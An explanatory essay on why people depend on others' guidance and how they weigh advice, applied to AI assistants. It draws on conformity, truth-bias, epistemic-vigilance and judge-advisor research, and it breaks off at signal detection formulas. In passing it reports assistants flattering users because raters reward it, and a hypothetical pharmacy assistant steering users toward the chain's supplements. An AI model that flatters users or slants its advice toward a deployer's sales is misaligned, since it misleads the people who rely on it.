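# Human dependence on good and bad outside influence, and what it means for how people relate to AI systems

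## Why people depend on outside influence

People get most of their beliefs from other people, and they base many of their choices on what others tell them. Influence, in the broad sense, is any effect one party has on another's beliefs, feelings or choices, whether it helps or harms. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have mostly studied influence between humans. A large part of humanity now also asks AI systems for facts, advice and comfort, so the older research also applies to people's relationships with AI.

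Suppose two people have type 1 diabetes, which is fatal without insulin. One sees a competent doctor, who tells her to inject insulin every day for life, and she lives for decades. The other sees a healer, who sells him a herbal cure that the healer knows is worthless and tells him to throw his insulin away, and he probably dies within weeks. Neither patient could explain what insulin does. Each obeys after asking a few questions, getting confident and kind answers, and remembering that a friend spoke well of the doctor or healer.

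Someone who watched only the patients would struggle to tell these two cases apart, because both patients are equally willing to follow instructions. This makes the second patient's mistake hard to correct, since a campaign that made everyone less willing to follow medical instructions might have saved him but might also have killed the first patient.

Even a good doctor has power she could misuse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, point out that doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. Every consultation therefore has the potential for harm. Whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does, which is one reason medical institutions train doctors in ethics.

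### Reliance, deference and dependence

Reliance is using another's judgement or help in place of one's own on a given occasion, as when a tourist asks a passer-by the way to the station. Deference is narrower. It is adopting a judgement because someone else holds it, without deciding the matter oneself, as when a diabetic injects insulin only because her doctor told her to. Dependence is an ongoing need for another's guidance or support, where going without it is hard or has bad consequences.

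Deference and dependence do not always occur together. A tourist can defer to a passer-by and never need her again. A lonely man may need his sister's call every evening yet reject every opinion she offers.

None of this is bad in itself. Sharma and colleagues make this point about deference, noting that children rightly defer to their parents. But they treat heavy dependence as a warning sign and grade dependence in four steps. At the first step, the AI system is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. The second involves habitual checking and some discomfort when the system is missing. At the third, the user has difficulty functioning without it and feels distress. At the fourth, the user cannot get through a day without it. People would ordinarily call the first step reliance, and dependence in the sense above begins around the third.

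### Childhood, copying and specialists

Human dependence starts with an unusually long childhood. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, explain this as time for learning. A large brain needs a lot of energy, and its benefits outweigh that demand only once a person has mastered skills that take years to learn. Ache hunters in Paraguay are most productive some time after they reach full strength, apparently because hunting takes that long to learn. Other adults have to feed the learner in the meantime.

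Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no individual is nearly clever enough to gather all the information needed to survive in even one habitat. For example, bitter manioc is a root crop that contains cyanide, and long leaching and toasting make it edible. But as Richerson and Boyd note, taking the example from Henrich, cyanide does serious damage over the years even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who tested each step by tasting the result would decide that some steps were pointless and drop them, slowly poisoning her family with nothing in her own experience to reveal the cause. She would do better to copy her mother's method exactly, even without knowing why it works.

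But the second cook would copy a useless step just as faithfully. In Richerson and Boyd's example, children readily adopt the concepts of both "oxygen" and "god", though they have no evidence of their own for either.

Researchers disagree about how much of human success copying explains. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people have an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them solve complex problems by themselves. Richerson and Boyd give culture a much larger role, but their account also depends on individuals who experiment, because there is little worth copying when conditions have just changed or a good new technique is still rare. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes most real learning as a mix of trial and error and help from others. So the claim that dependence is normal should be read modestly,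 as meaning that people do think for themselves but could not survive on what they learn that way alone.

Humans also learn from far more individuals than other apes do. A Hadza or Ache man watches about 300 other men make tools over his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males. Having more people to learn from improves the odds of meeting someone skilled, but it also exposes learners to more bad ideas. Parents are fairly safe teachers because they share the child's genes and usually the child's surroundings, though Richerson and Boyd add that parents and children have conflicts of interest too. A neighbour may live off different land, so that his methods fail on yours, or he may care less about your welfare and spread ideas that benefit himself, as the healer does.

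Adults still depend on others because they divide knowledge among specialists. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace task specialization to the social life of hunter-gatherers and regard it as irreversible. On the Northwest Coast of North America, boatbuilding was a specialized craft, and skilled builders moved fairly freely between communities. A family that wanted a boat had to trust the builder's skill, just as people today trust specialists when they board an aeroplane or swallow a tablet. A client who could check all of a specialist's reasoning would hardly need the specialist, so clients rely on the specialist's reputation or earlier work instead. Some philosophers defend this dependence as entirely reasonable.

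### Because others may be right, and because others may approve

People go along with others for two different reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these reasons their standard names, informational influence and normative influence. Informational influence leads people to accept what someone else says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads them to meet another person's expectations, when doing so brings good feeling and solidarity and failing to do so brings alienation. The diabetic who thinks "she's a doctor, she'll know" is under informational influence. The healer's patient is under normative influence if he has private doubts but stays because the other followers would despise him for leaving.

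The two usually occur together. Deutsch and Gerard separated them in a classic conformity experiment that asked students to judge the lengths of lines. Students who shared a group prize made an average of 12.47 errors in the direction of other people's false answers, compared with 5.92 for students without one. All the students answered anonymously and saw the same false answers, so the extra errors probably came from a sense of obligation. Seven of the 15 students in the prize condition mentioned this feeling unprompted, compared with none of the 13 others. The difference is large, though the samples are small.

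The distinction between informational and normative influence matters because the two have different effects and different remedies. Informational influence normally changes what a person privately believes, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, whereas a person under normative influence may say one thing and still believe another. Better evidence can correct a false belief that someone holds on another's word, but it does much less for someone who already has doubts and fears how friends will react. Privacy or different friends might help that person more. Normative influence can also be beneficial. Deutsch and Gerard observed that a group can expect its members to speak their own minds, in which case the desire for approval supports independence.

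Deutsch and Gerard also considered machines. Suppose a person judges which of two lines is longer, and a measuring instrument that has always been right gives the opposite answer. The person may well change their mind, but they thought one could hardly call that influence normative "except in the most indirect sense". Their example was a device that only returns a reading. An AI assistant can also thank, praise and sympathize with people, so experiments are needed to settle whether people seek its approval.

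### Four outcomes

Guidance can be good or bad, and a person can take it or refuse it. This gives four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the diabetic patients.

| | Good guidance | Bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken** | Sound reliance: she injects the insulin | Over-reliance: he gives up the insulin |
| **Refused** | Under-reliance: she distrusts the doctor and skips the insulin | Sound refusal: he walks out on the healer |

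The two errors need slightly stricter definitions than the table gives. Over-reliance means following wrong guidance when one's own judgement would have done better. If the patient's own plan was equally hopeless, the healer has still harmed or cheated him, but independence would not have saved him. Under-reliance means rejecting correct guidance when one's own judgement is wrong. Someone who has already worked out the correct answer herself loses nothing by ignoring the guidance.

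A hypothetical example shows how avoiding bad guidance can mean refusing good guidance too. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pieces of guidance are good, and that a person follows 90% of what she hears without telling good from bad. She follows 72 good pieces and 18 bad ones, and refuses 8 good and 2 bad. If a scandal then frightens her into following only half, she follows 10 bad pieces, 8 fewer than before, but refuses 40 good ones, 32 more than before. Whether she is better off depends on the stakes, since one of the 8 bad pieces she avoided might have been fatal. If most guidance were bad, following less of it would prevent more errors than it caused. But changing her general level of trust reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, she has to follow good guidance at a higher rate than bad, which requires telling them apart.

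### How a chat assistant is made, and who shapes what it says

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a large language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers run an enormous amount of writing through it and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next. To produce text, the program picks a probable next fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. At this stage it will continue any document, and it may follow a question with another question rather than an answer.

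A second stage of training turns the predictor into an assistant. In the common method that Sharma and colleagues outline, people compare answers, and engineers train a separate "preference model" to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The engineers then adjust the assistant towards answers that score highly. Developers now often add training examples generated from written principles, which they call specifications or constitutions. Human ratings are still central, though they can reward flattery over accuracy. Finally, a business that builds a product on the model, known as an operator, can write standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user often never sees.

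At least three parties shape the advice. Suppose the diabetic man uses a health assistant offered by a pharmacy chain. The developer's training largely determined how readily the assistant contradicts people. The pharmacy chain, as operator, may have instructed it to recommend the chain's own supplements. The man may write that he has already decided to stop his insulin and wants encouragement. The user's part is easy to underestimate. In the Claude conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw a risk of distorted beliefs, users most commonly sought out the distortion and built on it.

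A patient can at least see who the doctor is. A man who asks a pharmacy's AI assistant for advice reads only a fluent reply. If the recommendation is bad, he may not be able to tell from the wording whether the cause was careless training, the shop's commercial interest or his own leading question.

### The scale of use

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself on stage that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). OpenAI (2025) had claimed more than 800 million at the previous year's conference, so the number grew by roughly half. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which cited Business Insider. All these counts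 come from OpenAI.

A fraudulent healer misleads the people who consult him, but a developer that changes how it trains an AI assistant can change the advice that hundreds of millions of people get at about the same time, for better or worse.

Weekly user counts are a poor measure of dependence, though, because someone who asks for one pancake recipe counts the same as someone who consults the assistant before every decision. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, come closer to measuring dependence. They used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. More than one conversation in 10,000 was rated as showing severe "reliance and dependency", the top step of their scale. Such conversations are rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers call conservative,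 would have over 10,000 of them daily. The true number could be much higher or lower, because Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, one unhappy person can account for many conversations, and each conversation was rated in isolation, so a lasting need would show only if the user mentioned it.

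## How people decide whom to believe

A patient has to judge whom to believe before he can follow a good doctor and refuse a fraudulent healer. Psychologists disagree about how much of this judging people do. Some think people believe whatever they hear unless something stops them. Others think people check speakers and claims all the time, mostly without noticing.

### Belief as the default

Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves believing it. In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and two colleagues tested Spinoza's idea with a supposed lesson in the Hopi language. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) describes the experiment in detail. Participants read statements such as "a tica is a fox" for eight seconds each, and then saw the word "true"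 or "false". On some trials they also had to respond to a tone as fast as they could, which left them less attention for the label. Later they tried to remember which statements were true. The tone made little difference to true statements, which participants recalled correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements, correct recall fell from 55% to 35%. Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step, which the tone had interrupted.

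In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) turned from studying memory to studying judgement. Participants played trial judges and read crime reports in which false statements were marked in red type. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, readers with nothing else to do recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 when they made it look milder. Readers who also had to look out for the digit 5 in numbers crawling across the screen recommended nearly twice as long a sentence in the first case as in the second.

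The communication researcher Timothy Levine reached a similar view. According to his truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and don't consider deception until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of more than 24,000 judges, who classified 54% of messages correctly when guessing would have given 50%. The judges recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

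With accuracy that low, people can do better by believing everyone. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements a person hears are honest. If she believes them all, she is right 95 times. If she judges them as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's judges did, she is right about 60 times, because she rejects 37 honest statements to catch two or three lies. Believing everyone depends on lies being rare and doing fairly little harm, so it would not have helped the man who threw away his insulin.

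### Experiments that limit Gilbert's result

Hasson and his colleagues noticed that the Hopi statements were uninformative if false. A tica that is not a fox could still be anything else, so all you can remember is the original statement with a "false" label attached. Learning that someone does not own a television, by contrast, gives you some information about him. The researchers showed 20 students a series of faces with 48 statements about the people pictured. Interruption made students misremember statements as true, as Gilbert had found, but only when the statements were uninformative if false.

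In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement, for example that a man expects things to turn out for the best, and then had to recognise "optimist" as an English word. They took 626 milliseconds on average when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false and 698 when they did not yet know. If understanding a statement meant believing it, as Gilbert argues, they should have been as fast when they did not know as when they knew it was true. The samples are small, but the result is hard to reconcile with his account.

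The bias towards "true" also depends on plausibility. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with some implausible statements added, and the bias disappeared for those statements. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, Ford and Nadarevic (2025) found a similar pattern but traced part of it to guessing. People who had forgotten a label guessed "true" for plausible statements and "false" for implausible ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses the method, because a guess during the memory test is weak evidence of what someone believed while reading.

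False details in a coherent story still affect people's judgements, even when they know which details are false. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) played crime reports to 74 students and told them that one of the two speakers was reading out falsehoods. Half the students also had to count forms of a common French verb, as a distraction. The falsehoods swayed both groups' judgements of the criminals about equally, so full attention did not reduce the effect. In a later experiment the bias was much weaker when the statements came as a list instead of a story, which suggests that list experiments like Hasson's understate it. Gilbert was probably still wrong that belief is automatic and that distraction keeps it in place.

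### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued on evolutionary grounds that people must have some protection against being misled. If listeners believed everything, speakers would benefit from lying, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Yet people still listen to each other. Sperber and his colleagues called the protection epistemic vigilance, a set of mental checks on whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim is plausible. These checks can be quick and unconscious. The paper compared them to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but stay alert enough to step aside.

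This is closer to Levine's theory than it first looks. A listener who monitored nothing would never notice a trigger for suspicion, so his theory also has to assume some background checking. The remaining dispute is over how much checking people do before anything looks wrong.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are hard to fool and more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He thinks propaganda mostly fails unless it matches what people already believe, and that Nazi propaganda won support mainly where antisemitism was already strong. He also expects people who cannot think properly to become more stubborn, because they fall back on their earlier beliefs. The result for implausible Hopi statements fits this prediction better than it fits Gilbert's view.

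Mercier's examples are mostly of mass persuasion, however, whereas a healer talking with one patient can adjust his story to the patient's replies. Checking a claim against one's existing beliefs also gives little protection from a lie that fits them. A man who distrusts drug companies may find a healer's herbal cure more plausible than insulin.

### Whom children believe and copy

Young children know too little to check most claims, so they have to judge the speaker. In a standard experiment, two adults name familiar objects, and one makes mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe. The adults then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Three- and four-year-olds usually prefer the name from the adult who got the familiar objects right. In 2007 Elisabeth Pasquini and her colleagues varied the error rates. Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate adult even when she had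 been right 75% of the time and the other adult had been right 25% of the time. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the adults had made no mistakes.

Children find it harder to disbelieve a single speaker. In a 2010 study by Vikram Jaswal and his colleagues, an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in a place where it was not, and they kept believing her even after repeatedly finding nothing there. Other children, who saw the adult mark the wrong place with an arrow, soon learned to look elsewhere. Young children seem to struggle to discount speech in particular. The contrast with the naming experiments also suggests that a second informant helps, and someone who asks only one chatbot doesn't have a second informant.

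Children are even less selective about copying. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. One step, poking a stick into a hole in the top, did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species copied this step. When the box was transparent and they could see that the step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly dropped it, but the children mostly kept it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Derek Lyons and his colleagues reported in 2007 that it persisted even after they had trained children to point out silly steps and told them to leave those steps out.

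Lyons thinks children assume that an adult's deliberate action serves some purpose. Other researchers think children copy adults to fit in or to do things the proper way. Either habit would help a child learn to prepare manioc, because the steps that seem pointless remove the cyanide.

### What the cues reveal about a person and about a language model

Vigilance relies on cues that tend to accompany knowledge or honesty in people. Some of these cues reveal much less about a language model.

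Fluency is one cue people use to decide whom to believe. Someone who talks easily about kidney disease has usually spent years learning about it. A language model writes fluently about nearly everything because its training consists largely of predicting text, so a drug interaction it has made up reads as smoothly as a real one. Ease of reading can itself mislead people, because a statement they have seen before is easier to read and they are more inclined to believe it, even if it is implausible.

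A person's confidence is informative because most people have some sense of how sure they are, and because confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. A chat assistant's firm tone may reflect only what human raters preferred during training. The model's internal probabilities can help show how certain it is, but users rarely see them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes software that presents a diagnosis as a clear outcome with no indication of confidence.

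People follow confident advice more often, even when the confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, showed participants household scenes and then tested their memory with two-choice questions. A supposed AI system or human partner suggested an answer to each question and rated it "very likely", "likely" or "as likely as not" to be right. Half the answers at every confidence level were wrong, but participants still followed the more confident ones more often, and to about the same degree for the AI system as for the human. Honest confidence ratings would therefore be useful, because people would probably act on them.

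A surgeon's track record is informative because the next operation calls on the same skills as the last. A language model's abilities can vary in less familiar ways from one task to another, and a developer can replace the model without changing the product's name. But researchers can test a model far more extensively than a doctor, using thousands of questions, and the results are good evidence where the questions resemble the user's own. In another of Allan's experiments, which used fictitious track records, participants followed a partner said to have given eight correct answers in ten more than one said to have given six in ten. The difference was again the same for AI and human partners.

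Personal experience with an AI system is a poor substitute for a track record when the user cannot check the answers. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' views of its competence depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it tailored its advice to them. Five days is hardly long enough to learn whether relationship advice was good, so participants may have relied on familiarity instead of evidence.

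People infer goodwill from shared interests and from help that takes the helper some effort. A sister who drives across town at midnight shows that she cares. An AI assistant can produce a sympathetic sentence with almost no effort, and would give much the same one to a stranger with the same problem. Whether the assistant feels anything is a separate question, and in practice it is more useful to know who trained it and who pays for it. For example, a pharmacy chain's assistant can be consistently kind while recommending supplements the chain sells.

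Checking whether a claim is coherent helps in judging AI, but less than it does in judging people. A claim that contradicts known facts deserves suspicion whoever makes it. But liars have to remember their stories and sometimes slip, whereas a language model generates each sentence to fit the text so far, including its own earlier mistakes and any false assumption in the user's question, so its answer can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Explanations may not expose the error either. In a 2021 study cited in Communications of the ACM, adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct.

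People also consider what a speaker stands to lose by lying. A doctor who lies to patients risks her licence, and a neighbour who lies risks his friendships, so their willingness to vouch for a claim is some evidence that it is true. A language model has no licence or friends to lose. Its developer and the business that deploys it can lose customers and lawsuits, but a single bad answer in a private conversation will seldom lead to either. The model also lacks some common human motives for lying, such as hiding an affair or paying off debts, though the companies still have commercial motives.

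### Tests of vigilance towards AI advice

People have to know what a source is before they can judge it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines how people respond to advice when they believe they know its source. It used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read advice written by a language model, though half of them believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. The advice shifted their judgements by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the supposed author made no significant difference,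 even though participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

In the second study, 490 people first tried out an assistant named AdviceAI, which gave half of them good answers and the other half deliberately useless ones. One person who asked about lazy teammates was advised to try daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version at −33.4 and the good version at 38.0. Yet when AdviceAI later gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, both groups shifted their views towards that advice by about the same amount.

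This seems to conflict with Allan's finding that reputation matters, but Allan's participants had a stated score to go by and factual questions whose answers they could barely remember. Landes's participants could read the new advice and judge it for themselves. After reading it, those who had seen the useless answers raised their average rating of AdviceAI to 0.6.

The third study tested whether people were weighing the reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also got good reasons, another got only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Good reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points away from the recommendation, although the researchers had not predicted this and treat it with caution.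 They conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" unless they notice a clear warning sign.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Everyone can see why $300 is better than $200, so people given a bare recommendation could have supplied the reason themselves. Still, *Justification optional* also found, in an experiment with 1,269 people, that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. The same was true when they thought the adviser was human, so shallow checking is not limited to advice from AI.

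People's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to how closely they follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Landes's participants trusted the human more but followed both advisers equally. The ratings may differ because Landes used identical texts for both advisers, while Maier's chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the humans did.

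People can become more careful when mistakes have consequences. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and they more often admitted they did not know. In a further study with 853 people, the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it, and having money at stake still improved their accuracy. But having AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong.

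## How much weight people give to advice

A person who hears an opinion that differs from her own can ignore it, adopt it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists have spent about thirty years measuring where people settle, first with human advisers and later with algorithms and AI systems.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In the usual procedure, a participant called the judge estimates a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest or the distance between two cities. The judge sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a second estimate, often with a reward for accuracy. The adviser is usually another participant, but may be an expert or an algorithm. The adviser normally gives a number without reasons, and the two rarely meet.

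From these three numbers researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a train journey takes 100 minutes, hears 160 from the adviser and settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 minutes between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had switched to 160. The formula fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It also gives values below 0 when the judge moves away from the advice and above 1 when she overshoots it, so researchers usually drop such cases or trim the values to between 0 and 1.

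Many researchers treat 0.5 as the right weight when the judge has no reason to think either person knows more. Two people's errors often point in opposite directions and partly cancel when their estimates are averaged. If the journey takes 140 minutes, the judge was 40 minutes too low and the adviser 20 too high, but their average is only 10 minutes off. If it takes 170, both were too low, by 70 and 10 minutes, and their average is 40 minutes off. The average is then worse than the adviser's estimate but much better than the judge's, and she had no way of knowing whose was closer.

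### People usually give advice too little weight

People tend to move less than halfway from their own first estimate toward the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 sets of data from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because they also found signs that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Age, sex and national culture made no clear difference, but very few of the samples included children or old people, and according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), most such research comes from Western countries.

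What researchers told the judges about the adviser mattered more. Judges moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description made the adviser sound good, for example as an expert, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it made the adviser sound poor. Bailey and colleagues concluded that people respond to how accurate an adviser seems and not to how accurate the adviser is. The evidence that actual accuracy has no effect is thin, since they could establish it for only 35% of the results. With a neutral description, judges also moved further on forecasts and matters of opinion (55%) than on questions with one correct answer (35%).

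People also under-use what others know in other settings. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and counted 45 studies in which adults used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much. In one kind, participants design virtual arrowheads for a simulated hunt, and can either find out how well their own design did or look at other players' designs. They tend to choose their own results, although they would do better if they looked at other players' designs.

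This under-reliance on other people surprised researchers who see copying as the basis of human success. It also seems to conflict with the example of the cook who copies her mother's method for manioc step by step. One difference is that the cook cannot learn what she needs by tasting, whereas players in the arrowhead game get quick feedback from their own attempts.

An average of 0.39 would also result if 39 people in 100 fully adopted the advice and the rest ignored it, so a typical judge may not move 39% of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 responses from 49 studies and separated whether people ignored the advice, adopted it or compromised from how far they moved when they compromised. People compromised most often overall and fully adopted the advice fairly rarely, but in some studies they ignored it more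 often than they compromised. In an experiment on distances between European capitals, Himmelstein (2022) found that judges discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. A judge who is badly wrong may therefore discount good advice when it would help her most.

### Why people discount advice

The simplest explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so they have some grounds for preferring their own. Other researchers think that judges look for reasons to support their first estimate, that they overrate their own ability, or that the first estimate acts as an anchor and affects how they interpret the advice.

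In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested some of these ideas by secretly swapping answers. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers beside another participant's and let them revise. On one question, the "other participant's" answer was really the person's own, and the answer labelled as the person's own was a number the researchers had chosen. About three-quarters of the participants did not report noticing the swap. If people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them, these participants should have leaned towards the supposed advice, which was really their own answer. Instead, they favoured the number they wrongly believed was theirs, giving the supposed advice a weight of only 0.39, compared with 0.23 for real advice on the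 other questions.

The rise from 0.23 to 0.39 could mean that reasons matter a little, or only that the disguised answer felt familiar. In two more experiments, the researchers made the two numbers equally familiar or equally unfamiliar, and people gave the disguised answer weights of 0.26 and 0.29. In a fourth experiment, they asked people to answer as quickly as possible, to leave less time for inventing reasons, and the weight was 0.22. But this instruction shortened the average response time only from 6.3 to 5.4 seconds, so people may still have had time to think of a reason.

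Trouche, Mercier and colleagues argue that discounting advice is a form of epistemic vigilance. People's interests seldom match exactly, so when a message conflicts with someone's belief, it is safer to favour the belief unless the speaker gives a good argument or there is good reason to trust them. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* offers some support from a two-player game in which competition encouraged dishonest advice and reduced the players' influence on each other. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that being too trusting can be very harmful outside them.

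Discounting advice is harder to defend as sensible when people refuse a useful vaccine, which Morin and colleagues cite as evidence that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. They also consider the argument that discounting is rational for someone who believes she knows more than the adviser. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she would believe this about a random stranger on a subject neither of them knows well. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings.

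How people use advice seems to depend a great deal on whether they have already formed an opinion. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel in which people who had not formed an opinion before they saw the advice used it with little bias. The standard experiment always asks for an estimate first. People often ask a chatbot a question without making their own estimate, so they may not discount the answer as participants in the standard experiment do.

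### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues reported that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts and seeing its mistakes, even when it forecast better than a human did. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and two colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People in their judge-advisor experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

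The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because people in Dietvorst's experiments became averse to the algorithm only after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers later pooled 163 studies to find out when each reaction occurs, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment, and to prefer humans otherwise.

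*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reports a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, across 76,142 participants. It also argues that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. For example, some experiments ask people only to evaluate advice, while others make them decide whether to follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* treats this difference as central to the disagreement over AI aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways of reducing the aversion and found a modest overall benefit.

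### Advice from newer AI systems

Experiments by Landes and colleagues on moral advice and by Maier and colleagues on donations found little sign that AI advice and human advice differ in how much they move people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system, 0.55 to advice from a personal AI and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. The confidence interval for the company's system runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and overlaps heavily with the other two, so its lead could easily be chance. These weights come from a statistical model fitted to all the forecasts at once. The ordinary weight of advice was lower, at 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, which is close to the average that Bailey and colleagues found for older experiments. When participants saw forecasts from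 both AI systems, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own forecast.

In ordinary conversations with a chatbot, people often make no first estimate and receive no number as advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Such reports are closer to everyday use than estimates of distances, but they cannot show how much the advice influenced people, because some may already have been planning to do the same thing.

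### Telling good advice from bad

Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the person moved towards the truth. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) address this by modelling decisions that have a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous. They draw on signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer separates a real signal from noise, and treat correct advice as the signal.

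The model needs four numbers. The person is right with probability pH when working alone, and the AI system is right with probability pAI. The hit rate, HR, is the share of correct advice that the person takes when she was wrong. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the share of wrong advice that she takes when she was right. For simplicity the model assumes that the person and the AI system err independently and that she never changes her mind when they agree. Her accuracy with advice is then:

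accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI system are both right. The second covers cases in which the person is right, the AI system is wrong, and she keeps her answer. The third covers cases in which she is wrong, the AI system is right, and she switches to its answer.

In an illustrative example, a doctor is right 70% of the time on her own, and she accepts 93% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice. If the AI system is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 0.56 + 0.028 + 0.223, or about 0.81, so the advice helps her. If the system is right only half the time, her accuracy is 0.35 + 0.07 + 0.14, or about 0.56, and she would have done much better without it. The advice improves her accuracy only if the system is right more than about 67% of the time.

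Berger and colleagues split her behaviour into two parts:

discrimination: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

bias: c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

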